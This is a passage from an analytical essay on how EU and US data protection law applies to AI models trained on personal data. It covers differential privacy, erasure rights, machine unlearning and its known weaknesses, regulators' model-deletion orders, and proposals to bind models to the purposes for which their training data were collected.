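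Companies can fairly complain that they cannot plan around a legal status that changes when somebody else releases a better model. Fixing the status at release would be simpler, but it would remove protection just when identifying people became easy. The identifiability test partly addresses this problem because it already takes foreseeable technology into account. A developer that permanently publishes its model's weights should have to show that the weights would resist much better methods of identifying people than today's, whereas one that keeps control of its model could rely more on retesting.

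### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the most rigorous way to meet that standard, and the EDPB lists it among the techniques that authorities should look for. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training, so its guarantee does not depend on a future attacker's skill.

Let D be a training set that includes Ilse's file and D′ the same set without it. Training involves some randomness, so each set could produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for any group S of possible models,

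Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. The number δ (delta) allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails. In effect, the formula turns the EDPB's comparison with and without a person's record into a mathematical limit.

If δ is zero and an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that Ilse's file was in the training set, examining the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.97% when ε is 8. The last limit is almost no guarantee. A developer's statement that it used differential privacy therefore means very little without the value of ε.

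Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each training example can affect the weights and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained this way from the start, with an ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests. But the model answered only about 11% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, compared with about 40% for an ordinary Google model of similar size. Google compared its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

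The guarantee also covered each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose words filled dozens of passages would have much weaker protection. The chatbot company's guarantee would need to cover everything Ilse wrote as a single unit, which requires more noise or data from many more users.

The loss of accuracy from differential privacy is a strong reason not to use it when pretraining a flagship model, but a weaker reason not to use it for fine-tuning. The company could pretrain on less sensitive text and apply differential privacy only when it trains on users' conversations, where the model needs to learn common habits but not details about any particular person. Differential privacy is harder to use for a disease model because the noise tends to hide patterns that few patients share. Patients with rare conditions, whom the method protects best, may therefore also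 get the least accurate predictions.

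## Withdrawal, erasure and orders to delete models

Suppose the chatbot company fine-tuned its model on Ilse's conversations without differential privacy. She finds out a month after the release and wants her questions about seizures removed. The company can delete the messages from its training set in an afternoon, but it may not know whether the model's weights retain any of them. If they do, the company has no easy and reliable way to remove that information.

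### What Ilse can ask for

The GDPR gives her three ways to act:

- **Withdraw consent.** She can do this only if consent was the lawful basis for the training. She needs no reason. Under Article 7(3), however, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a training run that ended before she withdrew remains lawful.
- **Object.** She can do this if the company relied on legitimate interests or a public task. She must give grounds relating to her own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can prove compelling grounds that override hers.
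- **Request erasure.** Article 17 lets her ask the company to delete her data on certain grounds, for example because she has withdrawn consent or objected successfully, or because the processing was unlawful.

Withdrawal of consent, an erasure request and a deletion order can each lead to the messages being deleted from the training set. Even after a withdrawal alone, the EDPB expects the company to delete them unless another lawful basis justifies keeping them.

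These rights apply to a model's weights only if the weights still contain personal data about the person exercising them. In that case, the company needs a lawful basis for keeping the model, even if the original training was lawful.

The company also has to leave her messages out of later versions. But developers often build a new version by training the old weights further, and whatever those weights retained from her messages may carry over. To be sure of excluding it, the company would have to start again from a version it made before using her messages.

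### Research and completed work

A controller can refuse to erase data it needs for scientific research only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this narrowly. A study with many participants can usually continue without one person's data. The controller has a better case for refusing if the study is small and each person matters to the result, or if it is an unfinished study of changes over time. In one EDPB example, an institute researching the history of an open-source program may keep a developer's old first name in the record, because removing the entry would falsify the history.

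The biobank developer has several hundred thousand files, so it could hardly refuse to delete Ilse's. But if its model has memorised part of her file, it could argue that removing that data means retraining or scrapping the model, which would seriously impair the research. The EDPB's examples don't include a trained model. An authority should be slow to accept the argument, because the developer itself chose a design that makes removal difficult.

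Researchers can also refuse an objection if they need the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends this to companies that rely on legitimate interests, provided their interest coincides with a public one. They must still consider the person's circumstances. Someone with a rare disease, for example, may be identifiable even if a code has replaced her name.

Biobanks usually promise donors only partial erasure. If Ilse withdraws, a biobank will typically stop sharing her file and destroy what is left of her blood, but it will not undo completed work. This is sensible for published papers, because removing one donor would barely change an average and other scientists may need the original data to check the result. A model is harder to treat as completed work, because people keep running it and it may have memorised part of her file.

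### Models trained unlawfully

Ilse has a stronger claim if the company never had a lawful basis for the training. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said an authority can then fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, so the authority may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem. It can act even if nobody has asked for erasure.

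The EDPB then considered what the breach means for people who use the model afterwards, in three scenarios:

1. **The same controller runs a model that retains personal data.** If an authority orders the chatbot company to delete Ilse's data, the company cannot go on using them in the model. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes running the model unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run it, the earlier breach counts against the company in the balancing test.
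2. **A new controller runs a model that retains personal data.** A bank that licenses the model needs its own lawful basis and should have checked how the developer obtained the data. The EDPB expects it to consider where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. Riskier uses call for closer checks.
3. **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it.** Running the model then involves no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply and the unlawful training does not affect that use. The GDPR still covers whatever people later type into it.

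The second scenario gives customers a reason to question developers closely about their data, though a bank cannot check much if the developer publishes little about it. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must declare that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB says that an authority may take this declaration into account but need not treat it as conclusive.

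All three scenarios concern training without a lawful basis. The EDPB did not analyse training that had a lawful basis but was incompatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. A company that reuses old conversations may be more likely to have this problem than to lack a lawful basis.

### Whether anonymising cures the breach

The obvious objection to the third scenario is that the developer keeps what it gained. Suppose the chatbot company trained on Ilse's health messages unlawfully but used such strong differential privacy that the model revealed nothing about anyone. Her messages would still have helped the company make a better medical chatbot to sell. If the fine were smaller than the profit, the company would have gained from breaking the law, and a competitor that had asked its users first would be worse off.

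However, the company would have to prove that the model was anonymous, which would be hard for a language model trained on private conversations. Authorities also keep their powers over the training and the processing that made the model anonymous, so they can still fine the company and order it to delete the dataset.

It is less clear whether authorities could make the company delete the anonymous model. The EDPB refers here to its full list of measures, which includes erasing the model. But Article 58 of the GDPR covers orders to erase personal data, and the company would argue that the model contains none. National law may go further. The EDPB points out that Italy's data protection code forbids using data processed in breach of the rules, although a court would have to decide whether selling a model counts as using the data it was trained on.

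Anonymising the model does not excuse the breach, but it may let the developer keep the product. This is defensible as a way to protect privacy, because it rewards developers for building models that do not leak personal data. But it is a poor deterrent unless authorities consider the model's value when setting fines.

### Getting data out of the weights

The surest method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, because nothing can be recovered from a model that was never trained on the data. Retraining a small model takes modest resources. Shahi and colleagues retrained their EEG model in about a day, so a company with a brain foundation model of that size would struggle to argue that retraining is impossible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4, a frontier model, had cost more than $100 million to train, and no developer will spend that much each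 time someone asks for erasure. A developer could collect the requests and exclude those people's data from the next full training run, but the old model would stay in use until then.

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training. In the best-known method, SISA, the developer divides the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. If Ilse's messages are in one of 20 equal shards, the developer retrains only that shard's model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Twenty requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average, and 100 would affect nearly all of them. Using more shards reduces the computation for each deletion but leaves the developer with more models to train and maintain. According to *SoK* (2026), a review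 of the field, this trade-off will probably push developers towards approximate methods. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that work on split training has mostly dealt with the further training of pretrained models, because pretraining is so complex and uses so much data. That limitation matters less to the chatbot company, which used Ilse's messages only for fine-tuning.

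*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) splits a language model by data owner. Each owner trains a module alongside a frozen public model, and a router selects which modules process each piece of text. Taking out a module removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, with no retraining. The largest version had 37 billion parameters, and combining the modules improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks. If the company pretraining on EEGs built its model this way, the hospital in Ghent could take its module out when an agreement ended. To remove only Ilse's data, the hospital would have to retrain its module without her recording. Nobody could switch the module off in copies that others had already downloaded.

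Approximate unlearning takes less computation because the developer adjusts the finished weights. A common approach reverses ordinary training to make the correct answer about Ilse less likely, and uses a second set of examples to preserve the model's other abilities. However, a model can learn to avoid giving an answer while still retaining the information.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that personal details can be recovered from a model after unlearning. They trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 invented people, then tried to remove some of these details with five unlearning methods. After one method, the model usually produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of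 the model's ranking, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step.

They had full access to the weights and knew which method had produced them, which an ordinary user of a chatbot would not. Anyone who downloads published weights has at least the first advantage. Other results from 2026 point the same way:

- Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report that unlearned models quickly regain "forgotten" knowledge if someone trains them a little further. They propose a method that resists this much better, though their tests covered only three datasets.
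- *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can score well on standard unlearning tests and still give up the information in response to adversarial prompts.
- *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the weights. It uses a model's refusals to work out what its developer wanted it to forget, so an attempt to remove someone's secret could draw attention to it.

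A developer that relies on approximate unlearning should therefore not tell Ilse that it has erased her data unless it has tried to extract the data from its own model and failed.

The cheapest option is an output filter, which checks the model's responses before users see them and blocks anything about Ilse. The EDPB counts filters among the measures that can help a company pass the balancing test when it deploys a model. In a commentary on the EDPB's 2026 scraping draft, the law blog Privacy World objects that a filter only hides the data, which remain in the model's weights. It also calls the EDPB's comparison with search engines weak, because a search engine can remove a result for one person on request and anyone can verify the removal. Privacy World is right that a filter doesn't erase the data, but a filter still has some value for Ilse, who most fears her employer reading about her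 blackouts. However, it protects her only on the company's own servers, and the company may have to keep her name on a list to block it.

### Deletion orders in the United States

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models, although the United States has no equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it usually has to show that a company broke a promise or treated people unfairly.

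Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that the FTC's action against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, laid the groundwork for orders to delete models. The leading case is Everalbum, a photo app whose settlement became final in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with its users' pictures. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and criticised earlier settlements that had let companies keep such algorithms.

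Chopra thought Everalbum should lose its models because it had built them with photos it had no right to use in that way, whether or not anyone could extract a face from the models. This is the reverse of the EDPB's third scenario.

More orders followed. The FTC's *Programmatic Advances in the Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2025) lists "multiple actions requiring deletion of algorithmic work product" among the agency's achievements since June 2021. The table shows the main orders alongside other recent measures.

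| Measure | Data at issue | Effect on models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC, Everalbum (2021) | Users' photos and videos | Deletion of face recognition models |
| FTC, Weight Watchers (2022) | Data on children under 13 who used a diet app | Deletion of algorithms derived from them |
| FTC, Ring (2023) | Home camera videos that staff reviewed unlawfully | Deletion of models derived from them |
| FTC, Amazon Alexa (2023) | Voice and location data | No model deletion; ban on improving products with data that users had asked to delete |
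| FTC, Rite Aid (2023) | Shoppers' faces | Deletion of algorithms developed from the images |
| FTC, Avast (2024) | Web browsing records | Deletion of algorithms derived from them |
| Ireland, X (2024) | EU users' public posts | End to the use of those posts to train Grok; no model deletion |
| Italy, OpenAI (2024) | Data used to train ChatGPT, among other things | None; a court annulled the fine in 2026 |
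| FTC, OkCupid (2026) | Dating profile photos | None ordered |

None of the deleted models was a frontier model. Most performed narrow tasks such as recognising faces, and their owners could delete them and stay in business.

In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that they may break the law if they start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their policies (*Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*, FTC, 2024). It cited its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme and had changed its privacy policy, without telling customers, so that it could share their data (*FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, Security Boulevard, 2024).

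This comes close to purpose limitation because it holds a company to what it said when it collected the data, but it is much easier to satisfy. A company can avoid breaking a promise by not making one, and the warning poses little risk to a company that openly announces a change and applies it only to new data.

The FTC has since become less keen on ordering deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in breach of its privacy policy. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people regarded deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

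The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, 12 years after receiving them, along with the models it had trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether customers hold other models derived from them.

### European measures

European authorities have broader legal powers than the FTC but have taken less action against models. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest when it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT in March 2023. It lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and added age checks.

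In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained its models without an adequate lawful basis, given people too little information, failed to report a data breach, lacked age checks and failed to run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media, but it did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain anything, so the company could have kept ChatGPT's models even if the decision had stood.

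On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR, a company established in an EU country generally answers to that country's authority for its cross-border processing. Ireland's authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches from before that date. The court disagreed, because only a final decision determines which authority is in charge.

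The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. That may take a long time. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites the privacy group noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against major companies, with billions of euros still under appeal.

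According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled fine was the only final European decision about the launch of ChatGPT. The article argues that regulators achieved more without fines, for example when Meta postponed training on public posts. In August 2024, the Irish authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

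The X case came closest to affecting a frontier model, since it cut off data that the company was already using to train one. But X's promise covered only the posts and did not oblige the company to remove what Grok had already learned from them. Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek also leaves the model's weights unchanged, though it keeps the service out of the Italian market.

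The EDPB's proportionality test may keep large, widely used models from being deleted. Developers can more easily argue that deletion would be excessive when a model costs more and more people depend on it, and any one person's data also look less significant beside the rest. An authority therefore has a realistic chance of deleting a model only while it is still small or unreleased, before most of the people whose data it contains have heard of it.

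## Proposals to attach purposes to models

Deletion orders punish developers for breaking the law, so they don't help if a developer trains a model lawfully, makes it anonymous and then sells it for a use that the people in its training data would have refused. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose attaching a purpose to the model itself. The developer would state the purpose before training. Anyone who later obtained, changed or republished the model would have to keep to that purpose, even if the weights contained no personal data.

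### Two rules and a voice model

The proposal's rule for models allows people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were originally collected. Its rule for datasets requires anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove what those purposes were and follow them, even if the data are now anonymous.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict depression and anxiety disorders from people's voices. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings and medical records to improve diagnosis and treatment. The hospital anonymises the data, and the finished model is anonymous too. An insurer could then benefit in two ways:

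- **It buys the model.** The insurer runs it on recordings of people who ring its telephone hotline, and uses the results to assess their risk.
- **It obtains the anonymised data.** The insurer trains its own model on them, perhaps mixed with other data.

The GDPR restricts neither transfer. It applies once the insurer assesses a particular caller, but the insurer can ask for consent, and a caller who refuses may not get a policy. Such consent may well be invalid because the caller had no real choice, but somebody would have to challenge it. The model rule would forbid the insurer to use the hospital's model, and the dataset rule would forbid it to train its own. The same rules would stop an employer from using the model on job applicants. *AI models*, heise online's interview with Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, mentions a company that offers software to recognise depressed applicants by their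 voices.

The proposal would protect Ilse in a case that the biobank's contract does not cover. An insurer could no longer license a disease model trained on her file simply because the weights revealed nothing about her.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are less clear about how close a new purpose must be to the old one. The model rule, as worded, allows only the original purposes, but elsewhere they require only that the purposes be compatible. The strict wording would stop anyone from training a seizure detector on Ilse's EEG, because her neurologist ordered the EEG to diagnose her. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier presumably intend the looser version, since they want to encourage medical AI. They criticise the GDPR's compatibility test partly because companies apply it to themselves, and they want a public body to decide instead.

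### Power over people outside the data

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, give the fullest version of their argument. It has four premises:

1. A model trained on some people's data can predict facts about others. If a social media company trains a model to detect alcohol abuse from 1,000 users' behaviour, it can run the model on user 1,001.
2. Whoever holds the model has this ability before using it on anyone, and can pass it on. Holding a model is therefore a form of power over people who are not in the data.
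3. Individual rights cannot control this power. The 1,000 users have no say over an anonymous model, and user 1,001 may not know it exists or may be unable to refuse.
4. The law may act before harm occurs if a risk threatens enough people or important enough rights, as environmental law does.

They conclude that the law should control the purposes for which people train, keep and transfer models.

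The second premise is the most contentious. A psychiatrist who publishes a paper on how depression changes speech also helps strangers judge people who were never in the study, yet few people think readers should need permission to use it. A model differs mainly in scale, because an insurer can run it on every call at little cost without understanding how it works. The power a model gives also depends on what data its holder can run it on. A recruitment company with thousands of recorded interviews would gain much more power over job applicants from a model's weights than a hospital with no recordings of them. This is a good reason to regulate transfers of models used to make serious judgements about people, but a weaker reason to regulate the existence of every model.

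The fourth premise is a bigger problem for the dataset rule than for the model rule. Ruschemeier told heise online that there is "no constitutional basis for regulating anonymized data", because a liberal state must justify its restrictions and cannot assume that anonymous data will cause harm. She thought models would be easier to regulate because building them takes a certain infrastructure. This is true of frontier models, but a small company can fine-tune a voice model, and copying the weights takes almost no infrastructure.

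Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that patients volunteer for research because they trust it to serve the stated purpose, and that they may stop volunteering if insurers benefit. The evidence for such a decline is limited, since very few UK Biobank participants withdrew after news stories about insurers. But a hospital betrays patients if it recruits them to help improve psychiatric care and then helps an insurer reject people like them, whether or not others keep volunteering.

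### The test of a general-purpose model

Unlike the voice model, the chatbot company's model has no single obvious purpose. Its training data came from forum posts, manuals, novels and private conversations, which people wrote for thousands of reasons. The proposal could apply to such a model in three ways.

One option is to forbid the model, which the model rule implies if taken literally, because no purpose fits all the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier come close to this position for the most powerful systems. In their 2024 article, they say that purpose limitation should cover general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and that this rules out models with open purposes. A democratic process would instead draw up a list of permitted purposes, users and settings. They leave the list to later work.

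They justify such strict control partly by arguing that AI's benefits to society are still speculative in most fields, while its harms are proven. That claim was debatable in 2024, and it is harder to defend now that so many people rely on general-purpose models for programming and research.

A model could be permitted under a very wide purpose. *AI Model Registries* (2024) points out that official registers already record the intended use of medical devices, pesticides and chemicals. It suggests that a language model's developer could write "This model generates strings of text based on prompts". That may help an official who wants to know what kinds of model exist, but it would not limit the model's use, because it would also cover writing risk reports for an insurer.

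**The developer could exclude particular uses.** It could release the model for general use but bar customers from using it to, for example, assess insurance applicants or screen job applicants for illness. A list of exclusions suits a chatbot better than a list of permitted purposes, because nobody could write down everything people may reasonably ask a chatbot to do. But exclusions protect people only against misuse that somebody has foreseen.

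Whether to list permitted uses or excluded ones depends on the model. A hospital can reasonably limit a voice model trained on psychiatric patients to a short list of permitted uses, since it needs only a few. For a general-purpose model, only a list of excluded uses would restrict the model and still leave a usable product.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's registration system has a similar problem. Before training, a developer would assess all the ways others might reuse the model, intended or not. If any were high-risk, such as hiring, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. To publish the weights, it would then need the authority's permission, and the authority could insist on hosted access, where customers use the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Testing for high-risk uses is meaningful for a voice model. But almost any competent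 language model can sort job applications, so developers would have to register nearly all of them, and registration would not show which ones were dangerous.

### Innovation and enforcement

The objection that purpose limitation hinders innovation predates today's language models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who wrote that the value of big data lies in patterns nobody expected, so a rule that requires people to state the use in advance starts from a false premise. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their proposal would not restrict exploration. "Basic research" would count as a valid purpose, and researchers would need a new review only when someone wanted to put the resulting model to practical use.

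This works well for the hospital, but companies could exploit it by calling a commercial training run basic research and asking for approval once the model was finished. By then they would have spent the money, and the authority would be under pressure to agree.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, made a different case in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Purpose Limitation in the Generative AI Lifecycle* (2024), which responded to the ICO's reading of existing law, not to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier. It wanted the ICO to accept "training a large language model" as a sufficient purpose for the first stage, and to apply purpose limitation properly only when an organisation fine-tunes the model for a known use. For instance, an online retailer that fine-tunes a model on its customers' chat logs knows its purpose and can tell those customers about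 it.

The think tank believes the greatest privacy risks arise when an organisation fine-tunes and deploys a model, so it would let the original developer release the model without limiting later uses. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier believe the danger begins with training, because whoever holds the finished model can reuse it or pass it on, so they would require the original developer to set those limits. The think tank also argues that personal information cannot leak from a model if developers remove it before training. But developers' filters miss some of it, and researchers have extracted personal data from finished models.

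Enforcement is the harder problem. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's purpose limitation "rather toothless", but argue that their broader rule would do better because the GDPR relies too heavily on individuals to notice a breach and complain. Their rule would rely on a public authority, possibly the EU's AI Office, with a register of risky models and continuing supervision. They say the idea is not radical, since the European Health Data Space already lists permitted and prohibited purposes for health data.

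An example from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier shows how easily someone could evade such supervision. A company could take a model that predicts hepatitis B from social media activity and build it into a larger hiring system. The system would output only whether to interview an applicant, and would never display or store a prediction about hepatitis. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the law must control transfers, because nobody can prove the misuse afterwards. This is a good argument, but it also means that an authority would struggle to enforce the purpose against anyone who already had the weights.

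Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal is therefore much stronger with hosted access, because the host can ask each customer what it is doing, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. But hosted access also leaves the weights with one company, which decides who may use them, and this conflicts with their aim of limiting the power of companies that hold models.

### Licences, codes and trusts

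Some restrictions on later use need no new legislation, because a licence can forbid certain uses of a dataset or model. OpenRAIL licences, for example, let people download and adapt a model but ban listed uses, and require them to pass the bans on to anyone they share it with.

*Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2019) found that the licences on popular AI datasets were often too vague to follow. Many banned "commercial use" without explaining whose intentions counted. A company employee might be doing fundamental research, while a university scientist's results might go straight to an office that sells patents. A company might also train a model for a charity and then want to reuse it elsewhere. "Research only" was no clearer, because research is often the first step towards a product. Some licences required people to share "derivative works" on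 the same terms, but it was unclear whether a model's weights counted.

Such licences put careful developers at a disadvantage, since they avoid data that less careful competitors use. Benjamin and colleagues proposed a standard licence that separately defines activities such as training a model and sets separate rights over what they produce. This would make a ban easier to understand, but the licensor would still have to discover the breach and go to court.

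Biomedical researchers have developed a more precise system for datasets, the Data Use Ontology. This standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health turns the terms of consent forms into codes that computers can read. One code allows health, medical or biomedical research but excludes studies of ancestry, which would have ruled out the migration research on the Havasupai samples. Other codes limit research to a particular disease, require ethics approval or forbid the development of general methods such as algorithms. Software can compare the codes with a researcher's request in seconds.

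Ilse's form would probably get the codes for health research and ethics approval. These would help the biobank's committee sort applications, but they would not settle whether training a commercial disease model is health research. The codes describe research on a dataset, so they don't cover what a developer's customers do with a model. A developer could attach them to the weights as a label, but the label would work only if customers respected it.

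In a data trust, members give trustees the power to manage their data or their rights over it, and the trustees must act in the members' interests. Trustees could negotiate with the brain foundation model's developer for Ilse and other patients. They could insist on hosted access, a ban on workplace monitoring and a new negotiation every three years, terms no single patient could demand. They would have little leverage if the developer could do without the patients' data, as the experiments with open EEG collections suggest it often could. They would also represent only the trust's members, not the office workers whom an attention monitor might harm and whom Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier most want to protect.

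| Approach | What it binds | Who enforces it | What happens if the weights spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose limitation for models | Training, use and transfer | A public authority | The purpose still applies, but breaches are hard to find |
| Data licence | The licensee's use of the dataset | Whoever licensed the data | It is often unclear whether the terms cover the model |
| Model licence | People who accept its terms | Whoever licensed the model | Later users may never see the terms |
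| Data Use Ontology | Requests for a dataset | The access committee | The codes have no effect unless the developer adopts them |
| Hosted access | Each customer's use | The host | The host loses control |
| Data trust | What the developer agrees with the trustees | The trustees, through the courts | It depends on the contract |

Engineers have also tried to build the limit into the data. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) describes a way to recode images so that one authorised model can still interpret them, while other models mostly fail. This could stop someone from running released data through their own model. But it ties the data to a model rather than to a purpose, so the authorised model's owner could still use the results for another purpose, such as pricing insurance.

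### Whether people keep to the terms

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where developers put a model into an application, they dropped the restrictive clauses by using a permissive licence for the application.

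The same thing happens when developers adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to change from restrictive ones, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to more open ones. Many developers may not think about the original model's licence. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examined 337 GitHub discussions about licences. Only six concerned whether a project's licence was compatible with that of a language model it used.

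These studies track licence terms, not how people use the models. A developer could wrongly label a restricted model as free for any use but only use it to summarise recipes, and an insurer could keep the right licence file and ignore it. A new label doesn't cancel the original terms, but the next user will probably read only that label, so a ban on insurance scoring could disappear from view without anyone deciding to remove it. If terms disappeared at the same rate at every step, only about a quarter of models would still carry them after three steps. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's public register would help because later users could look up a model's purpose without relying on its label.

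### What the AI Act already does

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier first wrote about the EU's AI Act before lawmakers had finished it. Their German article covers the final text and makes the same main criticism, that the Act regulates what people do with AI systems but largely does not address whether a system's purpose matches that of its training data.

Most of the Act's duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", which means the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system intended for hiring, or for pricing life or health insurance, is high-risk. Its provider has to manage risks, test the system and document how it works. If a company gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, it takes on the provider's duties.

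The Act does not cover the hospital's voice model if the hospital developed and used it solely for research. If the insurer buys the model and turns it into a pricing tool, the insurer must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, one of which comes close to purpose limitation. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to consider the origin of their training data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. But the Act does not require the new purpose to be compatible with the original one, so the insurer could record the original purpose as "psychiatric research" and still use the model for pricing.

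The Act bans some uses, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This might stop an employer from running the voice model on job applicants, but depression is an illness as well as a mood, so the employer could argue that the ban does not apply. Only one of the original bans directly targets how developers gather data. It forbids indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage to build face recognition databases.

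| Provision | Effect on use | Effect on the source of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | Bans particular uses | Bans indiscriminate scraping of faces for recognition databases |
| High-risk rules | Set duties according to the intended purpose | Require attention to the original purpose, but not compatibility with it |
| Change of purpose | Makes whoever creates a high-risk use responsible for it | None |
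| Public training summary | None | Reveals types of source, but not why people provided the data |

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the Act relies too heavily on providers' own descriptions of their purposes, and that private standards bodies will write much of the detail with little democratic control. For general-purpose models, the Act drops the idea of a single intended purpose and adds duties for models with systemic risk. It identifies these largely by technical measures such as computing power, which are a poor guide to whether someone could misuse a small medical model.

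Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have also had to publish a summary of the training content, even if they publish the weights. In the European Commission's template, they list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, and state whether they trained on their users' data. The company pretraining on EEGs would probably not have to publish a summary, because the Commission generally counts only large models that generate language, images or video as general-purpose. The chatbot company would have to publish one, and Ilse could learn from it that the company had trained on users' conversations, but not whether hers were among them or whether anyone had checked that training was compatible with the original purpose of answering her questions.
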